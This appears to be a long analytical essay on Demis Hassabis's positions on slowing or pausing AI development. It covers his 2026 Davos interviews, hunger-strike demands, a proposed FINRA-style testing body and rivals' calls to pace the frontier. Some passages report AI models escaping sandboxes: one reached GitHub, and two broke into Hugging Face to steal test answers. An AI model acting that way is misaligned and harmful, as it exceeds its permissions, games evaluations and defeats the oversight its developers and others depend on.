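The institution could also speed up the development of AGI. CERN's founders pooled their money to do more physics sooner than any of them could have done alone. The EU borrowed the name for a plan to accelerate AI development. A laboratory that combined the best researchers of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and their Chinese competitors would also combine their trade secrets, and it might have more computing power than any one company. If it worked at full speed, it could well reach AGI before any single company would have.

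The period before a joint project took over would also be risky. If companies knew the project would take over near AGI, each would have a reason to get as far as possible beforehand to gain more influence inside it. Each could also use a strict definition of AGI to deny that it was near.

Whether an international AGI project slowed development would depend more on its rules than on its resemblance to CERN. A charter could forbid members to train comparable models elsewhere, cap the computing power of each new training run, and require agreement that the previous model was safe before work began on the next. Without such limits, the project would be a very well-funded AI lab. Governments could also agree to the limits, and so slow development, without building a shared laboratory.

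## Hassabis's answers at Davos in January 2026

Hassabis discussed the pace of AI in three interviews around the World Economic Forum's January 2026 meeting in Davos. He spoke to Emily Chang of Bloomberg and Reed Albergotti of the news site Semafor, and Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist interviewed him and Dario Amodei together on stage. He sounded in favor of a slower pace each time, but only Chang asked him about a pause.

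The Bloomberg interview was on 20 January at Bloomberg House in Davos, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), which summarises the whole 26-minute conversation. The session with Amodei was probably on the same day. The World Economic Forum transcript gives no date, but Kahn (2026) described the session on 23 January in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. Albergotti spoke to Hassabis before both events, while Hassabis was preparing to travel, and Semafor last updated the article on 21 January.

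### Chang's question and the answer

Chang asked Hassabis to suppose that every other large AI company in the world would agree to stop building bigger models for a while, "to give regulation time to catch up, to give society time to adjust". "Would you advocate for that?" she said.

"I think so," Hassabis said, adding that he was already on record about what he would like to see. He had always dreamed that scientists would collaborate as AGI came close, and he mentioned his CERN idea. But he said a pause "unfortunately" needed international collaboration, and that one company, one nation or even the West could not usefully pause unless the whole world agreed, "at least on some kind of minimum standards". Cooperation between countries was "a little bit tricky at the moment", he said, and that would have to change.

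Hassabis answered Chang's question about companies with a condition about countries, which is harder to meet than hers. Her question assumed that every big AI company in the world was willing to stop, which would include the Chinese companies and so most of the rivals he worries about. He may have been thinking that a state could start its own project, or that a new company could replace one that had stopped.

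Hassabis's mention of minimum standards makes it harder to tell what he was asking for. If a pause requires the whole world to take part, a single government can prevent it by refusing. If it requires only global agreement on minimum standards, the leading companies could pause once those standards were in place, even if some countries had not paused. The standards he mentioned on stage with Amodei were safety rules for deploying AI, which a country could accept while training larger models as fast as it liked.

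Hassabis also changed the timing in his answer. Chang's question was about regulation and society, which are struggling to keep up with AI now, but Hassabis talked about the final steps to AGI, which he put at five to ten years away that week. "I think so" could therefore mean that, if everyone joined, he would back a pause immediately, as Chang's wording suggests, or when AGI was near, as the rest of Hassabis's answer suggests.

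His doubts about a pause by the West alone fit what he told Chang about China. He thought Chinese companies were perhaps six months behind the leading labs, and he named ByteDance as the most capable of them. On that estimate, Chinese labs would catch up six months into a year-long Western pause and could then pull ahead. But he also said that Chinese companies had not yet shown they could innovate beyond the frontier, and that DeepSeek had relied partly on the outputs of Western models. If he is right, a Western pause would slow Chinese labs too, because they would have less to learn from. The West might gain a good deal more than six months, so "no use" seems too strong.

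Hassabis had changed his mind less than it may have seemed. He refused to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought only the signatories would stop. Chang removed that problem by assuming in her question that everyone was willing. She did not address his other objection, that computing power would build up during a long halt, and he did not mention it in his answer.

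### "You could just slow down"

Hassabis brought up the pace of AI himself on the Forum's stage. Beddoes had asked whether a popular backlash might push governments into foolish policies. He said that people's fears about jobs were reasonable, and that the industry should do more obviously beneficial work, like AlphaFold. He then turned to the competition between companies and between the United States and China, and said that international understanding on minimum safety standards was "vitally needed". He also thought that "a slightly slower pace" than people were forecasting, himself included, might help society get this right. He added that this "would require some coordination".

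How much the labs would have to slow down depends on whose forecast is correct. Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of the decade. Amodei thought AI might be better than humans at everything in one to two years, or a little longer, because models were already writing much of the code at Anthropic and would soon speed up the research that produces new models. A slightly slower pace might add a year or two if Hassabis is right. But if Amodei is right, the labs would have to take several times as long as they otherwise would just to match Hassabis's forecast, and then a little longer.

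"I prefer your timelines," Amodei replied. "I'll concede." He was only wishing that AGI were harder to build than he believed, not supporting a slowdown. A few minutes later he asked what should happen if he was right and AGI took one to two years: "Why can't we slow down to Demis's timeline?"

"Well, you could just slow down," said Beddoes.

Amodei said no, because he saw no easy way to enforce an agreement with America's adversaries. He wanted the United States to stop selling them advanced chips instead. The contest would then be "between me and Demis", he said, and he was very confident they could work it out.

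Hassabis wanted China to agree to slow down, while Amodei wanted to keep it from getting the chips to keep up, so that the leading Western labs would need to agree only among themselves. Amodei's approach resembles the hope Bostrom had expressed at Asilomar, that whoever was ahead would have enough of a lead to use some of it for safety. It would avoid the need for a treaty, but it depends on the American government blocking chip sales, which at the time the government wanted to allow. When Beddoes put to him the administration's reasoning that sales would tie China to American supply chains, Amodei compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea because Boeing would make a profit.

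Hassabis also left some competitors out of his account of who would remain in the race. OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI were all building frontier models, and none of their heads was on stage. Two friendly rivals might well reach an agreement, but they could not bind the other three. If the United States had cut China off from chips to stay ahead, Chinese leaders might also be less willing to accept the shared standards Hassabis wanted.

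At the end of the session, Beddoes suggested that everyone should perhaps hope the two men took a little longer, to give the world more time. "I would prefer that," Hassabis said. "I think that would be better for the world." She replied, "Well, you guys could do something about that," and closed the discussion.

It would have been useful to hear Hassabis's reply, because he had spent part of the same session describing how Google was speeding up. He said he had always been confident of getting back to the top of the leaderboards, and that Google was getting used to shipping its models "more and more quickly" into its products. He saw this as a recovery after others had overtaken the lab. Someone can honestly work hard in a race while wishing it were slower, but Hassabis led one of the fastest labs, and he did not mention anything that Google might do more slowly.

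At an AI summit in India the following month, an interviewer did ask Hassabis whether he had the power to slow progress and give experts more time. According to *Urgent research needed to tackle AI threats, says Google AI boss*, he called his company important but "only one player in the ecosystem", which is accurate but is something the head of any other lab could also say.

### Welcoming a shortage

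Hassabis told Albergotti that AI's slower growth might be a good thing, but he was talking about limits that nobody had chosen for safety. One was a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. He expected something else to run short once that shortage ended. Labs also have to divide their computers between training new models and running existing ones for a growing number of users. He also thought that commercial pressure had made companies more secretive about their research, so ideas spread more slowly than before.

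He welcomed the delay because there were many questions to think through before AGI, from commercial to philosophical, and not much time. Chang gave a similar reason for a pause.

A shortage has some advantages over an agreement. It affects every lab, so none loses its place by slowing down, although some suffer more than others. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, which Hassabis described to Chang as a strength. A shortage also needs no inspectors, because labs cannot secretly use more memory chips than manufacturers have made.

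But the timing of a shortage doesn't depend on how dangerous AI models are. Memory may be scarce while models are fairly harmless and plentiful by the time models become dangerous, since manufacturers respond to high prices by building factories. A lab that is short of chips also won't necessarily use the extra time for safety research. It may give its chips to paying customers first and leave its safety researchers waiting for computing power.

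Chang asked Hassabis about a deliberate slowdown, in which a lab would choose not to build something it could have built and accept the consequences. Welcoming a shortage requires no such sacrifice. Google was also working to end the shortage for itself. Semafor reported that the company was planning an unprecedented expansion of its data centres to train and run AI models, even as the head of its AI lab saw a benefit in growing more slowly.

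It is also uncertain how much secrecy slows the field. Albergotti wrote that people at the top labs usually tell him it makes no difference, because staff change employers so often that the companies might as well publish. If Hassabis is right and secrecy does slow progress, it could be a poor way to do so, because labs that stop publishing may also stop sharing ways to make their models safe.

### What he left out

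Hassabis did not say when a pause should begin. His answer to Chang tied it to AGI being close, but Kahn reported that he said the same week that today's systems were "nowhere near" AGI. Anyone who shared Amodei's forecast would have wanted to start preparing at once, but on Hassabis's own forecast, he would not have had to act on his answer for several years.

He did not name a threshold either. He told Chang that current models could not come up with original scientific hypotheses, could not go on learning after their training, and were much better at some tasks than at others. He presented these gaps only as research problems, and thought that fewer than five breakthroughs might remain before AGI. Labs could treat such breakthroughs as warning signs and agree, for example, to stop and take stock when a model began to learn continuously in the real world. Two labs could easily disagree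 about whether a model had really done this, but they would know roughly when to start talking.

Hassabis was equally vague about who would join a slowdown. He told Chang he was on good terms with nearly all the leaders of the other leading labs, and that Google worked closely with Anthropic on safety and security protocols. This was the closest he came to a practical plan if governments could not cooperate. He did not say that he had asked any of the other leaders whether they would pause, or that any had agreed.

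Chang asked Hassabis what he would advocate, and he answered as an individual, without promising that Google would stop. He ran the lab at the time, but Pichai ran the company, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the votes at Alphabet. According to Stellar Moments, Hassabis told Chang that Brin was working closely with the Gemini team, down to the details of its algorithms. Even if others had agreed to stop, Hassabis would have had to persuade Pichai, Page and Brin before Google paused anything.

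Hassabis also did not say how long a pause should last or what should end it. Chang had asked about a pause to let regulation catch up and society adjust, and neither aim has an obvious end point. The mathematical analysis Hassabis described to Fry in 2022 would at least have given researchers a way to tell when they were done.

### The hunger strike

Four months earlier, protesters had asked Hassabis for almost exactly the statement that Chang got from him. In early September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, the leader of Stop AI, was on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanding an immediate halt to frontier AI development. Others soon began similar strikes in London. Denys Sheremet, 25, stopped eating outside Google DeepMind's headquarters on 5 September, according to Pulse's *AI Safety Activists Launch Hunger Strike at Google DeepMind*. Michaël Trazzi posted on 9 September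 that he was on the fifth day of his own fast there.

The London demand was more modest than Reichstadter's. Dazed quotes an open letter asking Hassabis to declare publicly that DeepMind would "agree to halt the development of frontier AI models" if its main rivals, Western and Chinese, did so too. Particle News described the demand as a commitment to release no new frontier models if rivals made similar commitments. That would let a lab keep training models in private, whereas the letter asked for a halt to development.

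Trazzi was asking for a conditional statement, not for Google to act alone, and he thought this was reasonable given what Hassabis had said in public over the years. Some people who shared his fears argued that he should instead ask Hassabis to call on governments to stop everyone, because the companies would almost certainly not all stop unless the American government made them.

Google DeepMind did not immediately respond to requests for comment about the protest, according to Particle News, and Hassabis does not seem to have replied publicly to the letter. Trazzi ended his fast on medical advice.

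Hassabis met part of the letter's demand in January, when he told a large audience that he accepted the principle of stopping if others did. But the letter asked for a statement about the lab, and he spoke only for himself. His condition was also harder to meet than the strikers'. They required the big companies in the West and China to stop, perhaps a dozen organisations, while he wanted the whole world to agree. A Google DeepMind statement in the letter's words would have been worth more than his answer, because other companies could have met its terms without waiting for every government.

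Hassabis's emphasis on international cooperation brought him closer to the strikers' critics, who thought the strikers should direct their demands to governments. But in that answer he did not call on any government to act, and said only that the present state of cooperation would have to change.

### Whether the answer cost him anything

AI safety advocates applauded Hassabis online. Some remembered that people had treated Trazzi's request as outlandish in September, before Hassabis more or less agreed to it.

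Robert Wright was less impressed. In his Nonzero newsletter of 23 January, he pointed out that nobody expected all the other companies to be willing to pause any time soon, so Hassabis could say he would join them without much risk of having to do it. Hassabis himself came close to admitting this when he talked about international cooperation. On this view, his answer was little evidence of how he would behave if the others did stop.

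Wright still chose Hassabis over Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as the AI leader he would most trust with the planet's future. He reasoned that Hassabis had wanted international institutions for AI for years, whereas Amodei had argued in his writing for lasting Western superiority over China. Wright was not sure that Altman had much of an ideology. Years of consistent statements are better evidence than one interview answer, though still weaker evidence than actions.

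The best reply to Wright starts from the hunger strike. If such a statement cost nothing, Google DeepMind could have issued one in September and sent the protesters home. That it did not suggests that the company saw some cost. Once a lab has put its name to a conditional promise, journalists can ask whether it is helping to bring the condition about, and rivals can call its bluff by offering to stop. Investors might reasonably wonder what else it would agree to. (The company may also simply have preferred not to reward a hunger strike, which would explain its silence just as well.)

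Hassabis's answer could also be useful to the other labs. He often describes the AI race as a prisoners' dilemma, but if he meant what he told Chang, it is not one for him, because he would rather stop if all the others did. If other leaders feel the same way, the main obstacle to a pause is that the labs don't trust one another, and building trust is easier than talking people out of something they want. It is harder to say whether such a promise can bring about a pause.

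This reply is a better defense of the statement the strikers wanted than of the one Hassabis gave. "I think so" was a personal opinion in a live interview, which he could easily back away from and Google could easily ignore. He could have made it harder to abandon, and more useful, by asking Pichai to put it in writing for the whole company and by naming the firms that would have to join. Someone could also have asked Pichai and the heads of the other labs Chang's question, since a conditional offer from one of them means little until the others have answered.

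## The July 2026 proposal for a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown

On 14 July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a body to test the most capable AI models before companies release them. Nearly all of the essay is about testing, but in one clause he adds that the scheme could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs. This partly answers who would organise a slowdown, which he did not say at Davos.

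### The months before the essay

Hassabis had promised a plan in May. At Stanford, Levin asked him whether the labs should still regulate themselves or whether government should step in. Hassabis answered that "some form of government involvement" was part of the solution and that the matter was urgent. According to McDowell's transcript, he worried that regulation moves too slowly. He said something new appears in AI every week, so a rule from two years ago would almost certainly be the wrong one by now. He wanted rules that could change with the technology, and thought the leading labs should inform them because they see new problems first.

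On 2 June, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to create a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to their models, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Some people had wanted to make the scheme compulsory. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar, succeeded in keeping it voluntary and cutting the testing window to 30 days, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Under its terms, the order does not authorize a mandatory licensing system.

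Later in June the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for a time, and OpenAI made significant changes to its next model at the government's request. Both companies called these moves excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating with officials who had no established procedure to follow. Hassabis told Axios that the episode had been "a bit of a wake-up call". By July the labs had good reason to prefer a regulator with known rules, even a fairly strict one, and Hassabis had spent months describing his proposal to the administration, other lab leaders and European officials.

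### How the scheme would work

The essay begins with the problem Hassabis had described to Levin, a race between companies and between countries in which the technology moves faster than scientists' understanding of it. Hassabis wants the United States to act first because of its economic and technical position.

His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. The firms fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, supervises it. FINRA can draft its own rules, but the SEC has to approve them, as the law professor Andrew Tuch explains in Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l'IA* (2026). This arrangement would address Hassabis's complaint about slow regulation fairly well, because a private body can pay industry salaries and revise its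 tests without waiting for Congress. Federal supervision can also give the body's decisions legal force.

The AI body would get most of its money from the industry, and it would need a lot to pay for good researchers and the computing power for large-scale tests. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. Hassabis told Axios that independent members would hold a majority. He imagined winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, serving with representatives of industry and government.

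The body would choose benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and set a threshold on each. A model that reached the thresholds would be called "Frontier-class", and its maker would be called a "Frontier Lab". The body would encourage these labs to publish technical details of their models, protect them from intruders, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research. Hassabis expects companies to want the label, since it would show that they matter. Weaker models, such as those from most startups and universities, would be exempt.

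Benchmarks give a late warning, though, because nobody can score a model until it exists. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computation, which a lab can estimate before training starts. The American body would identify the labs to watch by their earlier models, but Hassabis does not propose letting it ask them what they are training next.

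At first, labs would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. This sets no minimum, so a lab could share its model two days before launch and still comply. In *A FINRA for AI?*, his Fortune newsletter about the plan, Kahn (2026) gives the period as "at least 30 days", which would be much stricter. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its maker could deploy it in the American market. Hassabis says this could follow quickly, but he doesn't say who would judge whether the tests were good enough.

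The testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. They would also check whether AI agents try to get around their safety guardrails or deceive people, and whether a model's reasoning appears as text that a person can read. The body would update the tests, perhaps every quarter at first, and drop any that had become too easy. The labs would help design the tests at first, but the body would later write its own, which the labs would not see. A lab that knows the questions can train a model to do well on them, even by accident, and the score is then a poor guide to how the model will behave elsewhere.

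### The clause about pace

Hassabis first describes measures that all concern release. He then writes that the framework could be "ratcheted up" if the situation became serious enough, and gives the example of a coordinated slowdown in development among the frontier labs, "if deemed necessary".

He does not say who would make that judgment. It could be the board, the SEC, the White House or the labs themselves, and whether a slowdown ever happened would largely depend on which it was. If the new body followed FINRA closely, a rule that slowed development would need the approval of a commission whose members the president appoints. In September, Trump dismissed warnings about AI's danger to humanity as hoaxes. The commission could therefore block a slowdown that a board of independent scientists had voted for.

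Hassabis also doesn't say in the essay what evidence would justify a slowdown. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported that the body could coordinate one "if major risks are uncovered". That would be a sensible rule, but it isn't in his essay. A failed test is the obvious trigger, but an accident might also be enough, or signs that AI systems were improving one another faster than people could check the results. He doesn't say how large a majority the board would need, whether members from the affected labs could vote, how much the labs would have to slow down or when they could speed up again.

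The weakness of the penalties would be harder to fix. The strongest one proposed is to keep a model out of the American market. This would hurt a lab that wanted to sell the model next month, but it would have little effect on one training a system it did not plan to release for a year. The body could threaten to refuse that lab's future models, but it would first need a way to find out about the training.

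Some early coverage made the clause sound stronger than it is. In *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) wrote of a slowdown, but the page's headline gave the referee "the power to hit pause". The essay doesn't mention a pause or a mandate to slow development, and "coordinating" might mean only that the body would help the heads of the labs meet and agree on a schedule. A stronger reading is not unreasonable, since Hassabis wants compulsory tests and had told Chang he would support a pause under the right conditions. But in the essay, which he had months to prepare, he used a weaker word than "pause", which he had accepted from Chang.

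### One model's path through the scheme

Suppose a lab finishes training Model A in March. The model clears the benchmark thresholds, so it is classed as Frontier-class. The lab plans to launch it on 1 July and gives it to the standards body on 1 June. On 20 June the testers find that Model A will help plan an attack on a power grid if the user disguises the request, and they fail the model.

While the scheme is voluntary, the lab can launch on 1 July anyway. The main pressure against launching would be embarrassment, and Hassabis does not say whether the body would publish the result. Once a pass is compulsory, the lab cannot deploy Model A in the United States until it passes. It adds safeguards, resubmits the model, passes in August and launches on 1 September, two months later than planned.

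It has not delayed development. The lab's engineers have been able to use Model A since March, including to write code for its successor, Model B, and they may have begun training Model B in the spring. To slow development, the body would have to delay Model B. It could ask the lab to pause work on it until researchers understood why Model A had failed, and ask the other frontier labs to pause their next models for the same period so that the first lab did not fall behind. The ratchet clause is the only part of the essay that leaves room for this.

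A model can also cause trouble before anyone plans to release it. Kahn's newsletter reports that OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally in a sandbox, a closed environment without access to the wider internet. The model got conflicting instructions, one of which was to post its results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour looking for weaknesses in the sandbox and used them to reach GitHub. OpenAI paused the model's deployment and built new safeguards. A review in the last 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent the incident.

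Compulsory tests could still weaken the race indirectly. If every lab had to pass the same tests, a lab could no longer reach the American market sooner by skipping safety work. A lab that feared a two-month delay would also have a reason to study its models earlier. But it might hire more testers and keep training at the same speed, so the effect on pace is uncertain.

### From the whole world to a group of labs

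In January, Hassabis said that a pause was no use unless the whole world agreed, at least on minimum standards. The July plan needs one government and perhaps half a dozen companies to begin. In *AI*, a blog post about who should lead on the technology, Kellerman concluded that Hassabis thought it better to start in one country than not to start at all. She quotes a summary by the writer Sebastian Mallaby, who thought the main attraction of self-regulation was getting a well-funded and competent safety team without waiting years.

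A slowdown by American labs alone, under the American body, would be the kind Hassabis called useless at Davos. He probably does not intend that, since he hopes the scheme will lead to shared international standards, and the tests developed under it could supply a first draft of the minimum standards he mentioned in January. In January he thought a pause made sense only after nations had agreed to it, whereas the July proposal has American institutions go first in the hope that other countries will follow. This is more practical, but until other countries follow, he has no answer to his own objection that they would simply carry on.

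He does try to include foreign developers. The rules could apply to Frontier-class models from any country. Once a pass became compulsory, a Chinese company that wanted American customers would have to take the tests. Kahn thinks this could make the body the world's standard-setter in practice, much as many countries rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's judgement about medicines. But he points out that it would not stop a government from building a powerful model for its own army, since that model would never go on sale in America. A company could also choose not to sell to Americans. The body would have no authority over training in Beijing, so a slowdown that included Chinese labs would still need diplomacy.

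Open models would face the same tests as closed ones. The review before release matters more for them, because their makers cannot recall them. Hassabis wants labs to work with the body on critical vulnerabilities after release, but for an open model this work could do little more than protect people who chose to update. Keeping an open model out of the American market would also be difficult, because people could download it from a host abroad.

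Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open models could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities that no government could control. He stressed that the labs' more powerful closed models would bring risks as well. Three days after the essay appeared, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. Sacks blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models, according to Claims Journal. Supporters of Hassabis's plan could also have cited Kimi K3 as a reason to test foreign models.

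### Who liked it and who did not

Rivals were unusually positive about the essay. Altman called it "thoughtful", and Musk called it "a thoughtful framework overall" and a good starting point. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported it, as did Suleyman, Hassabis's co-founder, who works for Nadella. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent" and said that everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems. Even Sacks saw merit in the idea and preferred it to direct government regulation. None of them mentioned a slowdown in the reported remarks.

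Kahn gives some reasons for the warm reception. The Trump administration had repeatedly rejected a licensing regime, and the plan would start as voluntary, keep some distance from government and need no taxpayer money. The labs also had an interest in predictable rules, but they disagreed on how strong a regulator should be. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block unsafe models from the start. Altman preferred an American-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries as well as companies and use access to models and markets to make them comply.

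Kahn himself was more sceptical because of FINRA's record. Senator Elizabeth Warren has often accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to follow the rules properly. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, though the consultancy SLCG identified at least 13 that seemed to qualify.

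A regulator that hesitates to label a risky broker might well hesitate to tell its main funders to build their next product more slowly, which would cost them far more than the label would cost a broker. The comparison is imperfect because FINRA oversees thousands of firms, while the AI body would oversee a handful, with the press watching. But with so few members, each lab would pay a large share of the budget, and losing even one would hurt the body's finances.

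Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepted the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary system but told reporters that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies had met the standards. The analyst Carmi Levy called the plan "self-serving".

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, two of them former technical officials in the US government, thought a body like FINRA could work but that trust in it would depend on its design. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, they compared labs that pay their own testers to companies that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. They wanted neutral sources to fund the writing of standards and industry to fund only shared testing equipment. They also warned that a body with early access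 to every lab's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

Two of their other points bear more directly on a slowdown. Labs now choose whether to let outsiders test each release, and do so under non-disclosure agreements, so a lab that feared a bad result could refuse or restrict access. There is also no settled science of testing frontier models. Current tests may be able to show that one model failed one test, but telling several companies to slow down would require a judgement about where the whole field was heading, and the companies would dispute that judgement if the tests were weak.

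### Whether the body exists

Hassabis told Axios in July that "the noises I've been hearing" from the administration were "very positive". He wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of the year. For a few days this looked plausible. Claims Journal carried a Bloomberg report that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet reviewed it. It was unclear who would fund the regulator or what tests it would run.

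The administration circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for the leading labs, but the effort had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Earlier that month, the government had started its own voluntary reviews of new models but had not disclosed how they worked, according to Le360.

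Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Within days, OpenAI confirmed that the three were working together on Hassabis's idea, CNA reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he objected only to who would write the guardrails, not to the guardrails themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted binding international rules rather than voluntary industry standards.

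By 24 September the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and that FINRA is still the model.

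Without oversight, though, the plan lacks what gives FINRA's decisions force. The companies could test one another's models and publish the results, but they could not require AI to pass those tests before it is sold in the United States. They would also find it harder to coordinate a slowdown, because competitors who agree among themselves to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law.

The White House instead chose to have companies police themselves. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including Google, signed an accord that relies on each company's internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of the company's own board. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). It also has no shared testing body, and its listed commitments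 do not include a slowdown. Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). That report does not mention the standards body.

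As of early December 2026, the body does not appear to exist. The federal version has stalled, and there is no public sign that the labs have launched theirs, though their target date has not passed. Hassabis, who said he would give more time to policy after he became chair in August, was still arguing for international standards. On 4 December he went to Buckingham Palace to support AI principles that King Charles III was launching with the industry. Under those principles, developers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but the principles are not meant to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

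## Google's response to the September 2026 calls to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of Google's main rivals publicly called for slower AI development. Their calls came closer than any earlier event to testing Hassabis's statement to Chang in January that he would back a pause if everyone else joined, though none of the rivals offered to stop. Two of them did promise to let outside experts work inside their labs, and Google could have promised the same without waiting for a treaty or for China.

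### The employees' letter

The calls began on 28 July, two weeks after Hassabis published his plan for a standards body, when employees of the leading AI companies released a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they wanted only the option of slowing down later with a third party's support, not a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

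The signers were most worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. OpenAI had just added to the alarm by disclosing that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking.

On the first day the list had 1,134 signers, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, according to a copy posted on GitHub (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Google's share, about one in six, is low for a company with far more employees than Anthropic or OpenAI, though most Google employees do not work on frontier AI. The Google signers included Anca Dragan, who leads the company's work on AI safety and alignment, and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy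 officer.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. Google does not appear to have done so. Amodei signed it, but press accounts of the prominent signers do not mention Hassabis, who was still running Google DeepMind. He had already proposed most of what the letter called for, since his July essay allowed for a coordinated slowdown. Perhaps he or Google preferred to promote his own plan.

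Critics suspected that the labs wanted rules that would shut out competitors, or were advertising how powerful their products were. Robert O'Callahan, a senior engineer at Google, wrote that he had signed because he agreed with the statement and that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. He wrote of the belief that things were this serious, "Well, we do and it is disturbing" (O'Callahan, 2026, *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*). One engineer cannot vouch for more than a thousand people, but the suspicion fits Google's signers less well than the others, because they signed something their employer had not endorsed.

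### Amodei's essay

Six weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The other was that he thought the Hugging Face break-in could have happened at any lab. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

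He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced AI goes wrong. He believed researchers would now have plenty to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give a team of outside experts lasting, employee-like access. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety rules, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
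2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of the legal obstacles.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify that the others were complying.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once, whatever its rivals did. Amodei wanted governments to make the other companies match it.

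The first step makes the others possible, since no lab will slow down on a rival's word alone. But a lab could give evaluators full access and still train its next model at full speed. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, so he was proposing a slowdown, while Chang had asked Hassabis about a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders thought Amodei's proposal was much too weak, and wrote that you hit the brakes when you are racing towards a cliff.

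Hassabis had said in January that a pause by the West alone would be no use. Amodei thought democracies could slow down first, but by no more than their lead, or Chinese projects would overtake them. If the lead is only six months, as Hassabis estimated, it is too short for the year or two Amodei hoped for. Amodei wanted to protect this lead with the chip restrictions he had urged at Davos and by guarding models against theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

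### Who agreed to what

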